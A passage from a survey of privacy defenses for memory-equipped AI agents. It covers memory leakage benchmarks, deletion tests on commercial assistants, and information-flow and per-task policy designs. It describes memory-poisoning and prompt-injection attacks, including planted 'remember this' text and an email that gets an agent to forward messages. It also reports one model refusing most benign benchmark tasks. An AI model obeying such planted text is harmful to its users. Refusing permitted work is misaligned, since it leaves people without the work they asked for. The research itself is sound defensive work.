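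$$\text{Violation@}n=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\;\max_{t\in T_a,\;i\leq n}R(y_{t,i},a)$$

A fact therefore counts as leaked if it appears even once where it doesn't belong. With five messages for each of 46 tasks, a fact could leak in any of up to 230 messages, so a score of 25% does not mean that a quarter of messages contain a leak. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that a message includes, averaged over the tasks.

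| Model | Facts leaked at least once (Violation@5) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Mireshghallah and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two scores, but the table supports this only in part. GPT-5 did better than o3, Llama, Gemini and Mistral on both, though it may have had an advantage because it also wrote the labels. The trade-off is clearer when GPT-5 is compared with itself, because stricter privacy instructions made it leak less but also leave out more of what the tasks needed. Qwen-3 30B, however, leaked less when it reasoned before answering, with almost no loss of completeness.

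GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote five messages for each task instead of one, the figure reached 25.1%. This measure counts every fact that has ever leaked, so it can only rise as messages are added, but a real user's exposure builds up in the same way. Repeating identical prompts exposed more facts, which also means that GPT-5's choice of what to reveal was partly random, so one clean test run is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

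The researchers also tested larger memories. For five of the users, they kept the necessary facts the same and gradually added inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily as the memory grew, while its completeness stayed flat.

Many of the leaks were about a relevant part of the user's life but gave too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and leaked 14.3% of the inappropriate ones. Other leaks are harder to excuse, such as a message that gave a human resources department the case number of the user's divorce and another that told a landlord the user's nursing license was suspended.

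### Newer models and further training

These models date from 2024 and 2025. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users at once, tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model revealed personal facts with no bearing on the task 0.2% of the time, but it revealed private details attached to a relevant fact 35.7% of the time and facts that only looked relevant 42.9% of the time. PiSAs doesn't test long-term memory, but its results are consistent with those of CIMemories. A current model would probably not mention a guest's divorce to a hotel, but it might well tell the hotel why the guest needs a quiet room.

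Training can reduce leaks from memory. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model had leaked about 26% of the facts in CIMemories after 48 tasks. Training it with CI-RL, the keyword method described earlier, lowered this only to about 21%, while SELFCI, in which the model learns from its own outputs, kept it below 5%. Training for other goals can increase leaks. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful could make it worse at telling which memories a task called for. A model might, for example, bring an inheritance dispute into a visa application.

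### What commercial assistants store, show and delete

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot, in June and July 2026. Memory is on by default in all five. Users can turn it off, ask the assistant to remember something, and delete stored memories and old chats. Some assistants also have a page that lists what they remember.

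The researchers invented two people with 83 personal attributes each and revealed these in ordinary conversations, without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chats, checked the memory page and asked about each attribute. Finally, they deleted the memories, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Assistant | Attributes stored | Attributes on the memory page | Direct questions that revealed the attribute, before deleting memories | The same questions after deleting memories |
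|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

A user who checked ChatGPT's memory page would have seen about half of what it had stored. Deletion worked well for Claude and Gemini in this test, but made almost no difference for Copilot. In another set of Copilot accounts, however, the rate fell from 33.3% to 1.9% after deletion, so either deletion works inconsistently or something went wrong in one set.

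The study is small, and some providers may take longer than 48 hours to finish deleting. The researchers chose unusual values to make them hard for an assistant to guess, although this is difficult for facts like relationship status, which have few possible values. Still, ChatGPT mentioned a specific bowel disease and a visa approval after deletion, and it is unlikely to have guessed either. Users can't yet rely on deletion to keep a fact out of later conversations.

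Memory may also lead people to reveal more. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that, by the later sessions, conversations gave away more about the user when memory was on, in every model tested. A pilot found the same for all eight participants, although they were told not to state any personal attributes.

### Extracting and planting memories

How someone asks affects what an assistant reveals. Replika never revealed the user's legal name when Jarin and colleagues asked for it directly, but did so in 75% of attempts that added urgency or a cover story. Copilot revealed the user's age only when a task called for it. An assistant that refuses a direct question may still disclose the same fact while carrying out a task.

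The researchers also tested whether stored facts could reach a third party. They prompted Gemini, the only one of the five that sent emails on its own, to write to an outside recipient. The emails revealed the tested attribute 31.9% of the time, although it did not appear in the current conversation. Across all attempts, 71% of the attributes leaked at least once, including a miscarriage and the user's immigration status. Gemini protected identifiers such as account numbers much better than these life events, which suggests that its safeguards screen for data in a recognizable format.

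A memory can leak without appearing in the output. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gave models random sets of 15 memories and had an adversary guess from the response whether a particular memory had been in the context. For some memories, the adversary did better than chance even though the response never mentioned them. This resembles the implicit flows described earlier. A filter on outgoing text would find nothing to remove, so the reliable protection is to keep the memory out of the context.

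Attackers can also try to add memories. Jarin and colleagues pasted in text that contained the invented user's details along with phrases like "remember this", then asked for an ordinary task such as a summary. Copilot stored 65.1% of attributes, up from 39.8% in normal conversation, and Claude stored 47.0%, up from 31.3%. Claude had stored no identifiers from normal conversation but stored half of those in the pasted text. The assistants evidently treated wording inside a document as a request from the user, which an attacker could exploit.

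Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, summarizes a 2026 study that used this opening. Attackers got GPT-5.5 to store a false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts. In later tasks related to the attacker's goal, agents retrieved the false memory 94% to 98% of the time. After retrieving it, they acted on it as the attacker intended 60% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. These results come from controlled tests, and real attacks may succeed less often. A planted memory remains after the malicious document is gone, so the user may not know what is causing the agent's behavior.

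### Dividing memory into compartments

The simplest compartment is a separate store for each user, project or session. The agent can read only the current store, so a diagnosis in the "health" project stays out of the "travel" project. But Liu (2026) points out in *Authorization Before Context* that a store for each user can't separate what someone told the agent in private from what they said in a group.

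*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups memories under headings within a single store. A language model assigns each memory to one of eleven areas, such as health, work or housing, or creates a new heading if none fits. The acting model still sees every memory, so the method relies on that model's trained discretion, though its input is better organized.

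*PersistBench* (2026) counts a failure when a memory from an unrelated area influences the response, even if only the user reads it. On this benchmark, seven models given a plain list of memories failed in 56.2% of cases on average. Putting the memories under headings, including new ones, lowered this rate by 8.8 percentage points and slightly improved the use of helpful memories. Headings are worth using because they are easy to add, but the models still failed in nearly half the cases.

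Hannoon and colleagues also tried retrieving only memories above a similarity threshold. The failure rate fell only to 24.4%, and the models left a helpful memory unused in 71.3% of cases, up from 23.3%.

A purpose filter would instead record which tasks each memory may be used for. AirGapAgent's minimizer could similarly choose from the stored memories before the agent contacts anyone. Deciding which purposes are proper is the hard part. The labels in CIMemories are effectively a purpose filter, and GPT-5's answers left an average of 56 of 147 facts per task unsettled.

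Liu's design avoids judging content. Each memory keeps a list of the people who were present when the agent recorded it. If $V$ is the set of people in the current conversation and $\text{Aud}(m)$ is the memory's original audience, the memory may enter the context only if

$$V\subseteq\text{Aud}(m)$$

This rule has the same form as the FIDES confidentiality policy, but code applies it before the model reads the data. A diagnosis the user shared with the agent in private can't enter a group chat with a friend. Trip dates from the group chat can come up again when the agent talks to the user or the friend. If the software can't tell who is present, it allows only public memories. A planted memory can't spread beyond the audience of the conversation it came from, but it can still mislead the people in that audience, including the user.

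In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden memory entered the context. Liu acknowledges that this follows from the rule itself, so the test mainly checks that the software applies it correctly. The rule doesn't cover the agent's actions. If the user asks the agent to email a hotel while no one else is present, every memory enters the context. The agent would need either another check on the email or to count the hotel as present.

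### Carrying labels from one request to the next

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, extend information-flow control to stored results. In their example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user says to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. The invoice needs no hidden instruction to cause harm, because the agent only has to use the stored number. SPA handles each request as follows:

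1. As in CaMeL, a planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs. It sees the request and descriptions of earlier results, but never the results themselves.
2. Code works out the labels on every value in the plan and rejects the plan if a step would break a rule.
3. An interpreter runs the plan exactly as written. If anything fails, the request ends, and the planner doesn't get to try again.
4. Code stores each result with its label and a description of what it is.
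5. A later plan can include a step that retrieves the result, which brings the original label back with it.

Each value $x$ has a confidentiality label $C(x)$ and an integrity label $I(x)$, where a higher integrity label means more trusted. A tool $f$ may receive $x$ only if

$$C(x)\sqsubseteq C_{\text{in}}(f)\quad\text{and}\quad I_{\text{in}}(f)\sqsubseteq I(x)$$

Here $C_{\text{in}}(f)$ is the most confidential data the tool may receive, and $I_{\text{in}}(f)$ is the least trusted data it accepts. On Tuesday, the account number is still untrusted, so the payment tool can't use it. Likewise, the agent can't send a medical note to the hotel, however long ago it read the note.

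SPA also covers the implicit flows that FIDES does not. If the medical note determines whether a plan books a quiet room, the booking gets the note's label.

To test SPA, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests and ran 949 attacks, with GPT-5.4-nano as the planner.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
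| Planner sees stored results, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The last figure represents two runs, and SPA had already rejected the plan in both, so the benchmark probably miscounted them. But the attacks rarely succeeded even against the most open version. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks were a weak test of delayed attacks, and they report no separate leak rate for private data. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much protection the labels provide.

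It gives much better evidence of their drawbacks. The checks stopped about 45% of runs, mostly because a plan passed outside data to a tool that accepted only trusted data. With the checks on, memory itself worked well, and later plans retrieved an earlier result 89.9% of the time when one was available.

SPA may also fail to protect facts that the user typed in earlier requests. The planner receives records of those requests, and anything it writes into a plan gets the label of the current request. If the records include the user's wording, a diagnosis from an old request could enter a new plan without the restrictions it should have.

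### When a fact belongs in several compartments

A user who mentions a peanut allergy while booking a restaurant would want the hotel kitchen to know about it too. The designs differ in who assigns that information to a compartment and whether it can leave that compartment.

| Design | Who or what assigns the memory | What happens when the hotel needs the allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | The user or developer, through the choice of project | The agent can't find it, so the user has to repeat it |
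| Headings (Hannoon and colleagues) | A language model | The model sees it under one heading, along with everything else |
| Purpose filter | Whoever lists the permitted purposes | It gets through if the list covers hotels or meals |
| Original audience (Liu) | Code, from the list of people present | If the hotel counts as present, code blocks it, because the hotel wasn't in the restaurant conversation. If only the user counts, it gets through along with every other memory |
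| SPA | The developer's policy for each tool | It gets through only if its label permits, and an allergy taken from a medical note keeps the note's label |

The designs that protect the diagnosis most reliably are also the most likely to withhold the peanut allergy from a kitchen, since none of them accounts for the kitchen's need to know. Repeating the allergy in each project avoids this but leaves several copies to correct or delete later. Liu decided against letting the software widen a memory's audience, because it would have to infer who ought to know, and a wrong inference would be a leak. Girrens and Wang suggest labeling individual fields instead of whole results, which would let a developer give the allergy a looser label than the rest of the medical note.

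## Why fixed rules fall short when the right disclosure depends on context

A hotel kitchen should know about a guest's peanut allergy, but the hotel's advertising department doesn't need to. A rule based only on the type of information can't distinguish between the two. The rule also has to specify the recipient and the purpose, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

Suppose a personal agent holds 50 fields of user data, deals with 40 kinds of recipient and acts for 30 purposes. A complete table of what it may share has

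$$50\times40\times30=60{,}000$$

entries. Adding a single yes-or-no condition, such as whether the user has consented, doubles that to 120,000. Some entries also need more than a yes or no, because a hotel might properly receive a price range but not the exact budget.

People would fill in such a table with broad rules rather than one entry at a time. If 12 of the 50 fields are medical, the rule "hotels receive no medical data" settles 12 × 30 = 360 entries at once. But it wrongly withholds the allergy from a hotel that serves food, so it needs an exception, and the exception is wrong for a hotel that serves no food. Broad rules are easy to write but fail in particular cases, and narrowing them reduces the failures but produces too many rules to write or check by hand.

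### Needs that arise partway through a task

AirGapAgent selects the data before the conversation starts, when nobody knows exactly what the task will require. It could give the agent everything the task might need. Suppose a trip has ten possible complications, each with a 10% chance of happening and each requiring one extra piece of data. On average the agent would need one of these pieces, but it would hold all ten, and the third party could try to extract the other nine.

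Some needs can't be listed in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Until the agent opens the email, neither the user nor the software has enough information to list the tools or data the task involves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts this with a phone app, whose developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and can declare its permissions at installation.

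### The broken lift

Suppose the guest had a knee operation in the spring, and the agent has asked a hotel for a room with breakfast. The hotel replies that its lift is broken and asks whether the guest can manage stairs. This is a sensible question, and a good human assistant would answer it.

A judge that never sees the hotel's message lacks the context that makes the question reasonable. Nothing in "book a room with breakfast" suggests that the hotel needs to know about a knee operation, so a careful data minimizer would leave it out. The agent then can't answer the hotel, or it might wrongly say that stairs are fine.

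A judge that reads the message can see the hotel's reason for asking, but a hotel that only wants health information could send the same message. The agent could ask the user, which takes some of their attention. The user can't check the lift either, but they know how much they mind the hotel knowing.

Structured fields help if someone foresaw the problem. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a dual-firewall design whose list has no field for general messages or requests. If none of the example conversations behind the list involved a broken lift, the verifier may drop a hotel's question about whether the guest needs step-free access, and the guest finds out about the stairs on arrival. With fields for "lift working" and "step-free access needed", the question gets through without any persuasive text. A lie gets through too,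 because "no" is a valid value for "lift working", but a lying hotel can learn from that exchange only whether the guest needs step-free access.

Requiring claims to be verified would guard against the lie. For example, the agent might accept that the lift is broken only if the lift's maintenance company confirmed it, assuming the company offered such a service. Confirmation would show that the hotel's question is relevant, but not how much the agent should reveal in reply, because a hotel with a broken lift can still ask for the guest's surgical history.

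Partial answers limit the detail. The agent could ask for a ground-floor room and say nothing about the knee, though the request itself is a clue. Let $p$ be the share of guests who have trouble with stairs, and suppose they all ask for the ground floor, as does a share $r$ of everyone else. The chance that a guest who asks has trouble with stairs is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,r}$$

With $p=10\%$ and $r=20\%$, this is about 36%, up from 10% before the request. If only 5% of other guests ask, it is 69%, but even then the hotel doesn't learn about the operation.

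The agent can often do better by asking the hotel how many steps lead to each available room and choosing one itself. A separate component could compare each number with the guest's records. It would receive only a number, so the hotel couldn't argue with it. The hotel would learn only which room the guest took. This works when the hotel can describe its options and let the user's side choose, but not when the hotel has to do something specific for the guest, such as arranging help with an evacuation.

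Together these measures make the lift case much less dangerous. They still need someone to decide whether a hotel may be told that a guest needs step-free access, and someone to work out how many steps are too many after a knee operation.

### Writing norms in temporal logic

A richer language can make fixed rules more sensitive to context. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues expressed the norms of contextual integrity in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Their rules refer to the people involved, the type of information, and what has happened before or must happen later.

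Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, explain how the rules combine. A positive norm says that a disclosure may happen if some condition holds. For example, HIPAA, the US law on health records, lets a clinic disclose records for treatment. A negative norm says that a disclosure may happen only if a condition holds. HIPAA requires the patient's authorization for most uses of psychotherapy notes. If $P_1,\dots,P_m$ are the positive norms that apply to a disclosure and $N_1,\dots,N_k$ the negative ones, the disclosure is proper when

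$$(P_1\vee\dots\vee P_m)\wedge(N_1\wedge\dots\wedge N_k)$$

so it has to satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative one. The norms apply to roles and categories instead of named people and single facts. Psychotherapy notes are a kind of health information, so a ban on sharing health information covers them too unless the policy makes an exception. This is how a few rules can fill thousands of entries in the table. Datta and colleagues report that they formalized the whole of HIPAA's privacy rule, along with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial data.

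The stairs question could have a negative norm like this one, where "Once" means at some earlier time:

$$\text{tell hotel of step-free need}\;\rightarrow\;\text{Once}(\text{user chose hotel})\wedge\text{Once}(\text{hotel reported lift fault})$$

The agent can then mention the need after the hotel reports a fault but not before, which a static table can't express. However, the logic checks only that the hotel made a report, so a false report also satisfies the condition.

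Other conditions can't be checked at the moment of disclosure. The slides *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* cite a Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act clause that requires a bank to notify customers that it shares their data, either before or after sharing it. If the bank hasn't yet sent the notice, a gate can't check whether the bank will send it later. Purpose and belief are even harder to check. HIPAA lets a hospital report a death to the police if it suspects a crime, but no database records whether that suspicion is sincere.

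Datta and colleagues therefore add audits. Their algorithm checks what it can against the records, marks each condition as true, false or unknown, and returns the part of the policy it couldn't check for later review. Human auditors assess conditions that involve purposes and beliefs. This is reasonable for a hospital, which an auditor can hold responsible afterward, but it helps less when a user's agent has already told a hotel about a diagnosis.

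### Policies written for a single task

Language models can write a new policy for each request, so nobody has to foresee every task. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built a prototype called Conseca that works as follows:

1. The user makes a request. A separate model reads it along with trusted context, such as the user's address book, file names and tool descriptions.
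2. The model writes a policy. For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and why.
3. The acting model works normally and can read untrusted emails.
4. Before each action, ordinary code checks the policy. If the action fails, the code returns the stated reason so that the agent can try something else.

For a request to answer urgent work emails, the example policy forbids deleting email. It allows sending an email only if it is from the user, goes only to addresses at the user's company, and has "urgent" in the subject line.

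Tsai and Bagdasarian ran 20 office tasks five times each with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none under a fixed policy that banned every change to files or email, and 12.2 under one that banned only deletion. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested.

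This is encouraging evidence that a policy can fit the task without stopping much of the work, although it comes from one planted message and an old model. Conseca protects the policy writer by never showing it untrusted text. This also causes Conseca's main limit, because the policy writer can't predict what a task such as "do what my manager's email asks" will require.

Progent lets the policy change during the task. In the to-do example, the first policy allows only a search for Alice's email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so a model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Code then compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. With $A(P)$ as the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only if

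$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. It looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If it finds one, the change needs approval from the user or an automatic setting. The solver can detect that permissions would grow even if a hidden instruction manipulated the model into proposing the change.

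Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where 39.9% of prompt injections succeeded without a defense. With only the first policy, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, 2.5% succeeded. With policy updates and automatic approval of every expansion of permissions, 1.0% succeeded. When a person instead reviewed the first policy and each expansion, none succeeded. Only 6% of updates would have expanded permissions.

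*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may cause Progent's updates to relax its limits. The solver addresses this risk when someone reviews the expansions, but not when the system approves them all, which is the setting used to obtain the 1.0% figure.

Neither design would do much to limit what the agent tells the hotel in answer to its question. The policies in both papers' examples restrict who receives a message but not what its body says. Once the agent may write to the hotel, it can describe the knee operation or the psychiatric diagnosis without expanding its permissions. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. To protect the diagnosis, a per-task policy would also have to cover what messages say, and the conditions these designs use, such as text patterns,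 would miss a paraphrase.

### Who should write the labels

Privacy Conductor's gate checks each document's labels to decide whether the model receives it, so the protection depends on who writes the labels. Thornton and colleagues tested whether a language model could write them.

The researchers invented a clinic with 105 documents and 24 people who might request them, which gives 2,520 combinations. With handwritten labels, the gate allowed 259 and refused 2,261, as intended. Models then labeled the same documents. Each label included a sensitivity level and the roles that may read the document. In the table, "wrongly" means contrary to the handwritten policy.

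| Model that wrote the labels | Sensitivity level matched | List of roles matched | Requests wrongly allowed | Requests wrongly refused | Decisions that varied over five labelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking off | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
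| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models were much better at describing a document than at deciding who should read it. Thornton and colleagues argue that no amount of reasoning would fix this, because the answer isn't in the document. HIPAA limits who may see a patient's record, but somebody at the clinic has to decide which nurse should.

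GPT-5.4 wrongly allowed the fewest requests, but it refused 100 of the 259 it should have allowed. Taking a majority vote across five labelings didn't help much either. With the vote, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly allowed 66 requests, more than in any of the five labelings alone.

One person wrote the reference labels, so some mismatches may be reasonable differences of opinion. The variation between labelings doesn't depend on those reference labels, because it compares each model's repeated labels for the same documents. The Claude models ran with default randomness and the GPT models mostly with the least possible, so the table isn't a fair comparison between the two companies.

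In a second test, the models directly judged 214 disclosures from HIPAA court cases. Only 20 of the disclosures were illegal, so a model that never prohibited anything could have scored up to 90.7%. The best model matched the courts 87.8% of the time and permitted 11 of the 20 illegal disclosures.

### When people disagree about the norm

A human author doesn't remove all the uncertainty, because people disagree too. PrivacyAlign's annotators disagreed over what counts as a leak, though this is indirect evidence because some of their disagreement was probably about what a message revealed rather than what it should have revealed.

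*Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong et al., 2016) proposed collecting people's privacy expectations and translating them into formal rules. This gives the rules a better basis than one developer's opinion, but a default policy that follows the majority could still get at least one rule wrong for most users. Suppose a policy has ten rules and 70% of people support each one. If their opinions on different rules were independent, only $0.7^{10}$, or about 3% of people, would agree with the whole policy. Real opinions are surely related, so the true share would be higher.

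People can also agree on a norm and disagree about the facts. Two guests might both accept that a hotel may ask about mobility when there is no usable lift, but disagree on whether a lift that works only in the mornings counts as usable. CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2019) reports that, for such disputes, Michael Tschantz and Helen Nissenbaum added a layer to their formal model that separates the norm from the interpretation of the situation. The layer makes the disagreement explicit, but somebody still has to choose an interpretation.

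Norms also change. SoS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* gives the example of a classroom discussion board whose rules match current expectations about student privacy until online courses change those expectations. A policy that was right at first can therefore become wrong without any change to the software.

### Where the judgment moves

All of these designs still rely on judgment. They differ in who exercises it and what that person or model has read by then.

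| Design | Who judges | What the judge has read | What happens to the stairs question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | Whoever writes the norms | Nothing from this hotel | The agent may answer if a norm covers lift faults, even if the fault is invented |
| Conseca | A model that writes the policy | The user's request and trusted context | The agent may reply to the hotel, probably with no limit on what it says |
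| Progent | A model that proposes changes, and whoever approves expansions | The model may read the hotel's message | The same, unless replying would need a new permission |
| Privacy Conductor | An accountable person or body | The documents and the rules of the organization | The gate withholds the surgical record unless its label lists hotels |

In the first, second and fourth designs, the hotel's message can't influence the rules. Progent's model may read the message, but code detects any attempt to expand permissions.

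A defender of trained discretion can reply that an isolated model can still misjudge what to disclose. If a data minimizer wrongly decides that a hotel needs a guest's psychiatric diagnosis, the guest is no better off than if the hotel had tricked the agent into revealing it. An isolated model also has less information, so it may make more mistakes when everyone is honest.

This is correct, and it means that isolation isn't always the better choice. Suppose a shielded judge leaks in a share $s$ of cases, whatever the third party writes. A judge that reads the messages leaks in a share $h$ of cases with honest parties and $a$ with attackers. If $q$ is the share of third parties that attack, the judge that reads the messages leaks more when

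$$q>\frac{s-h}{a-h}$$

With invented rates of $s=10\%$, $h=4\%$ and $a=60\%$, the threshold is about 11%. The shielded judge would leak more often overall if the share of hostile third parties were below that. But attackers can raise $a$ by improving their messages, which doesn't affect $s$.

The mistakes also differ in how easy they are to find and correct. GPT-5.4's labels wrongly allowed nine requests in each of the five labelings. An outsider who discovered such a stable mistake could exploit it against everyone under the same policy, but a reviewer could find it before any request arrived. Thornton and colleagues traced every wrongly allowed request to the list of permitted roles, which the clinic can edit.

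## What isolation costs in completed tasks, time and user attention

A wrong label or an overly strict rule may stop the agent from doing legitimate work until someone corrects it. Correct rules can also get in the way. Suppose a hotel emails the user to ask for a deposit by Friday. If the agent's planner can't read email, the request doesn't reach it. If the planner does read the email, the email's untrusted label may block the payment. A second model could read the email for the planner, but every extra model call takes time and money. The agent could also ask the user to approve the payment, which takes the user's attention.

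### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues divide tasks by whether the planner has to see the data before it can choose its actions. Let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data is $d$, and let $D$ be all the data the agent might find. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every case:

$$\bigcap_{d\in D}S(d)\neq\varnothing$$

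The task "Send my three latest emails to a colleague on Slack" is data-independent because the agent fetches and forwards the emails whatever they contain. Sending a summary instead is also data-independent, because a quarantined model can write the summary without changing the planner's steps.

The request "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent. One item might require a payment and another a calendar entry, so the planner can't choose its tools before reading the list. Any untrusted text in the list then enters the planner's context, and the policy may block the payment. FIDES can instead give the planner a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed set, but this helps only if someone can list the choices in advance.

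### What FIDES costs on AgentDojo

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. Its 97 tasks are spread across four simulated environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and files (40 tasks), Slack (21), a travel service (20) and a bank account (16). Code checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal in each task.

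Costa and colleagues classify 20 of the 97 tasks as data-dependent, and 16 of those are in banking and Slack. The table shows the share of tasks GPT-4o completed in 2025 without attacks. The "ordinary agent" reads all tool results directly.

| Setting | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
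| Travel | 10% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 44% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 43% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES's task completion rate was about 46 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's in banking and in Slack, where data-dependent tasks are common, and 16 points lower in the workspace. In travel, it completed fewer tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. The policy rarely blocks the travel tools, so hiding data helped little there, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables that replaced the hidden data. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

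The paper's headline figures are narrower comparisons. Under the same policy checks, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 points with o1. This gain is the benefit of hiding data once the checks are in place. With the checks off, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the ordinary agent, solely because of its added machinery. The headline loss of 6.3 points is for o1, and the loss with GPT-4o was 23.7 points.

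With GPT-4o, switching from an unprotected agent to FIDES cut the share of tasks completed by about 34 points, from 84.3% to 50.0%. None of the earlier figures measures the full effect of this switch.

AgentDojo's scoring is also somewhat generous. A simpler version of FIDES that could never read untrusted data still got credit for some tasks that require reading it, either because it guessed correctly or because doing nothing counted as success.

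### Fixed plans with newer models

CaMeL's planner writes its whole program before it receives any results, so it should have even more trouble with data-dependent tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this with current and older models on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, which is about as hard as the original for agents without CaMeL. They also used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial equipment tasks such as finding which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor.

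| Model | AgentDojo tasks, no CaMeL | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

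Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks even though none involved an attack, possibly because it recognized the benchmark as a security test. Its AgentDojo figures cover only the other 45 tasks, so the drop from 91.1% to 84.4% is a difference of three tasks. If refusals count as failures, its completion rate fell from 69.1% to 53.6% with CaMeL.

Most failures happened because the agent discovered partway through that it needed another step. An ordinary agent can add one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its program. Agents also sometimes continued with the wrong data. If one agent couldn't find records for the requested dates, it might return records for nearby dates, and the program that requested them would use them without detecting the mismatch. A travel-booking agent could book the wrong nights in the same way.

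CaMeL's planner also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to every tool description.

These figures measure only the effect of the fixed plan, because the researchers ran CaMeL without data policies. A policy that stops private data from reaching the wrong recipient would probably also block some legitimate calls, as SPA's label checks did.

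### FlowSeal and permission to share

FlowSeal lets the agent read everything and checks what it sends, so its planner can handle data-dependent tasks normally. Shim and colleagues found that it completed 72.4% of harmless requests, compared with 75.9% for the consent rule, the best of the prompt-based defenses. The 3.5-point difference looks small given that the consent rule leaked far more under their attacks.

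Switching off the part of FlowSeal that intercepts tool calls gives a better estimate of the loss in completed tasks. Without interception, the agent completed 81.2% of harmless requests, about 9 percentage points more than with it. Interception reduced the share of items leaked under the shared-work attack from 28.4% to 0.5%.

Those harmless requests involved no sensitive data. Shim and colleagues also tested legitimate requests for sensitive records whose owner would consent if asked. The right response was to ask the owner and then share the records. FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of them, while the other defenses shared between 61.0% and 85.6%. This is a serious failure for a user who wants a new doctor to receive an old diagnosis.

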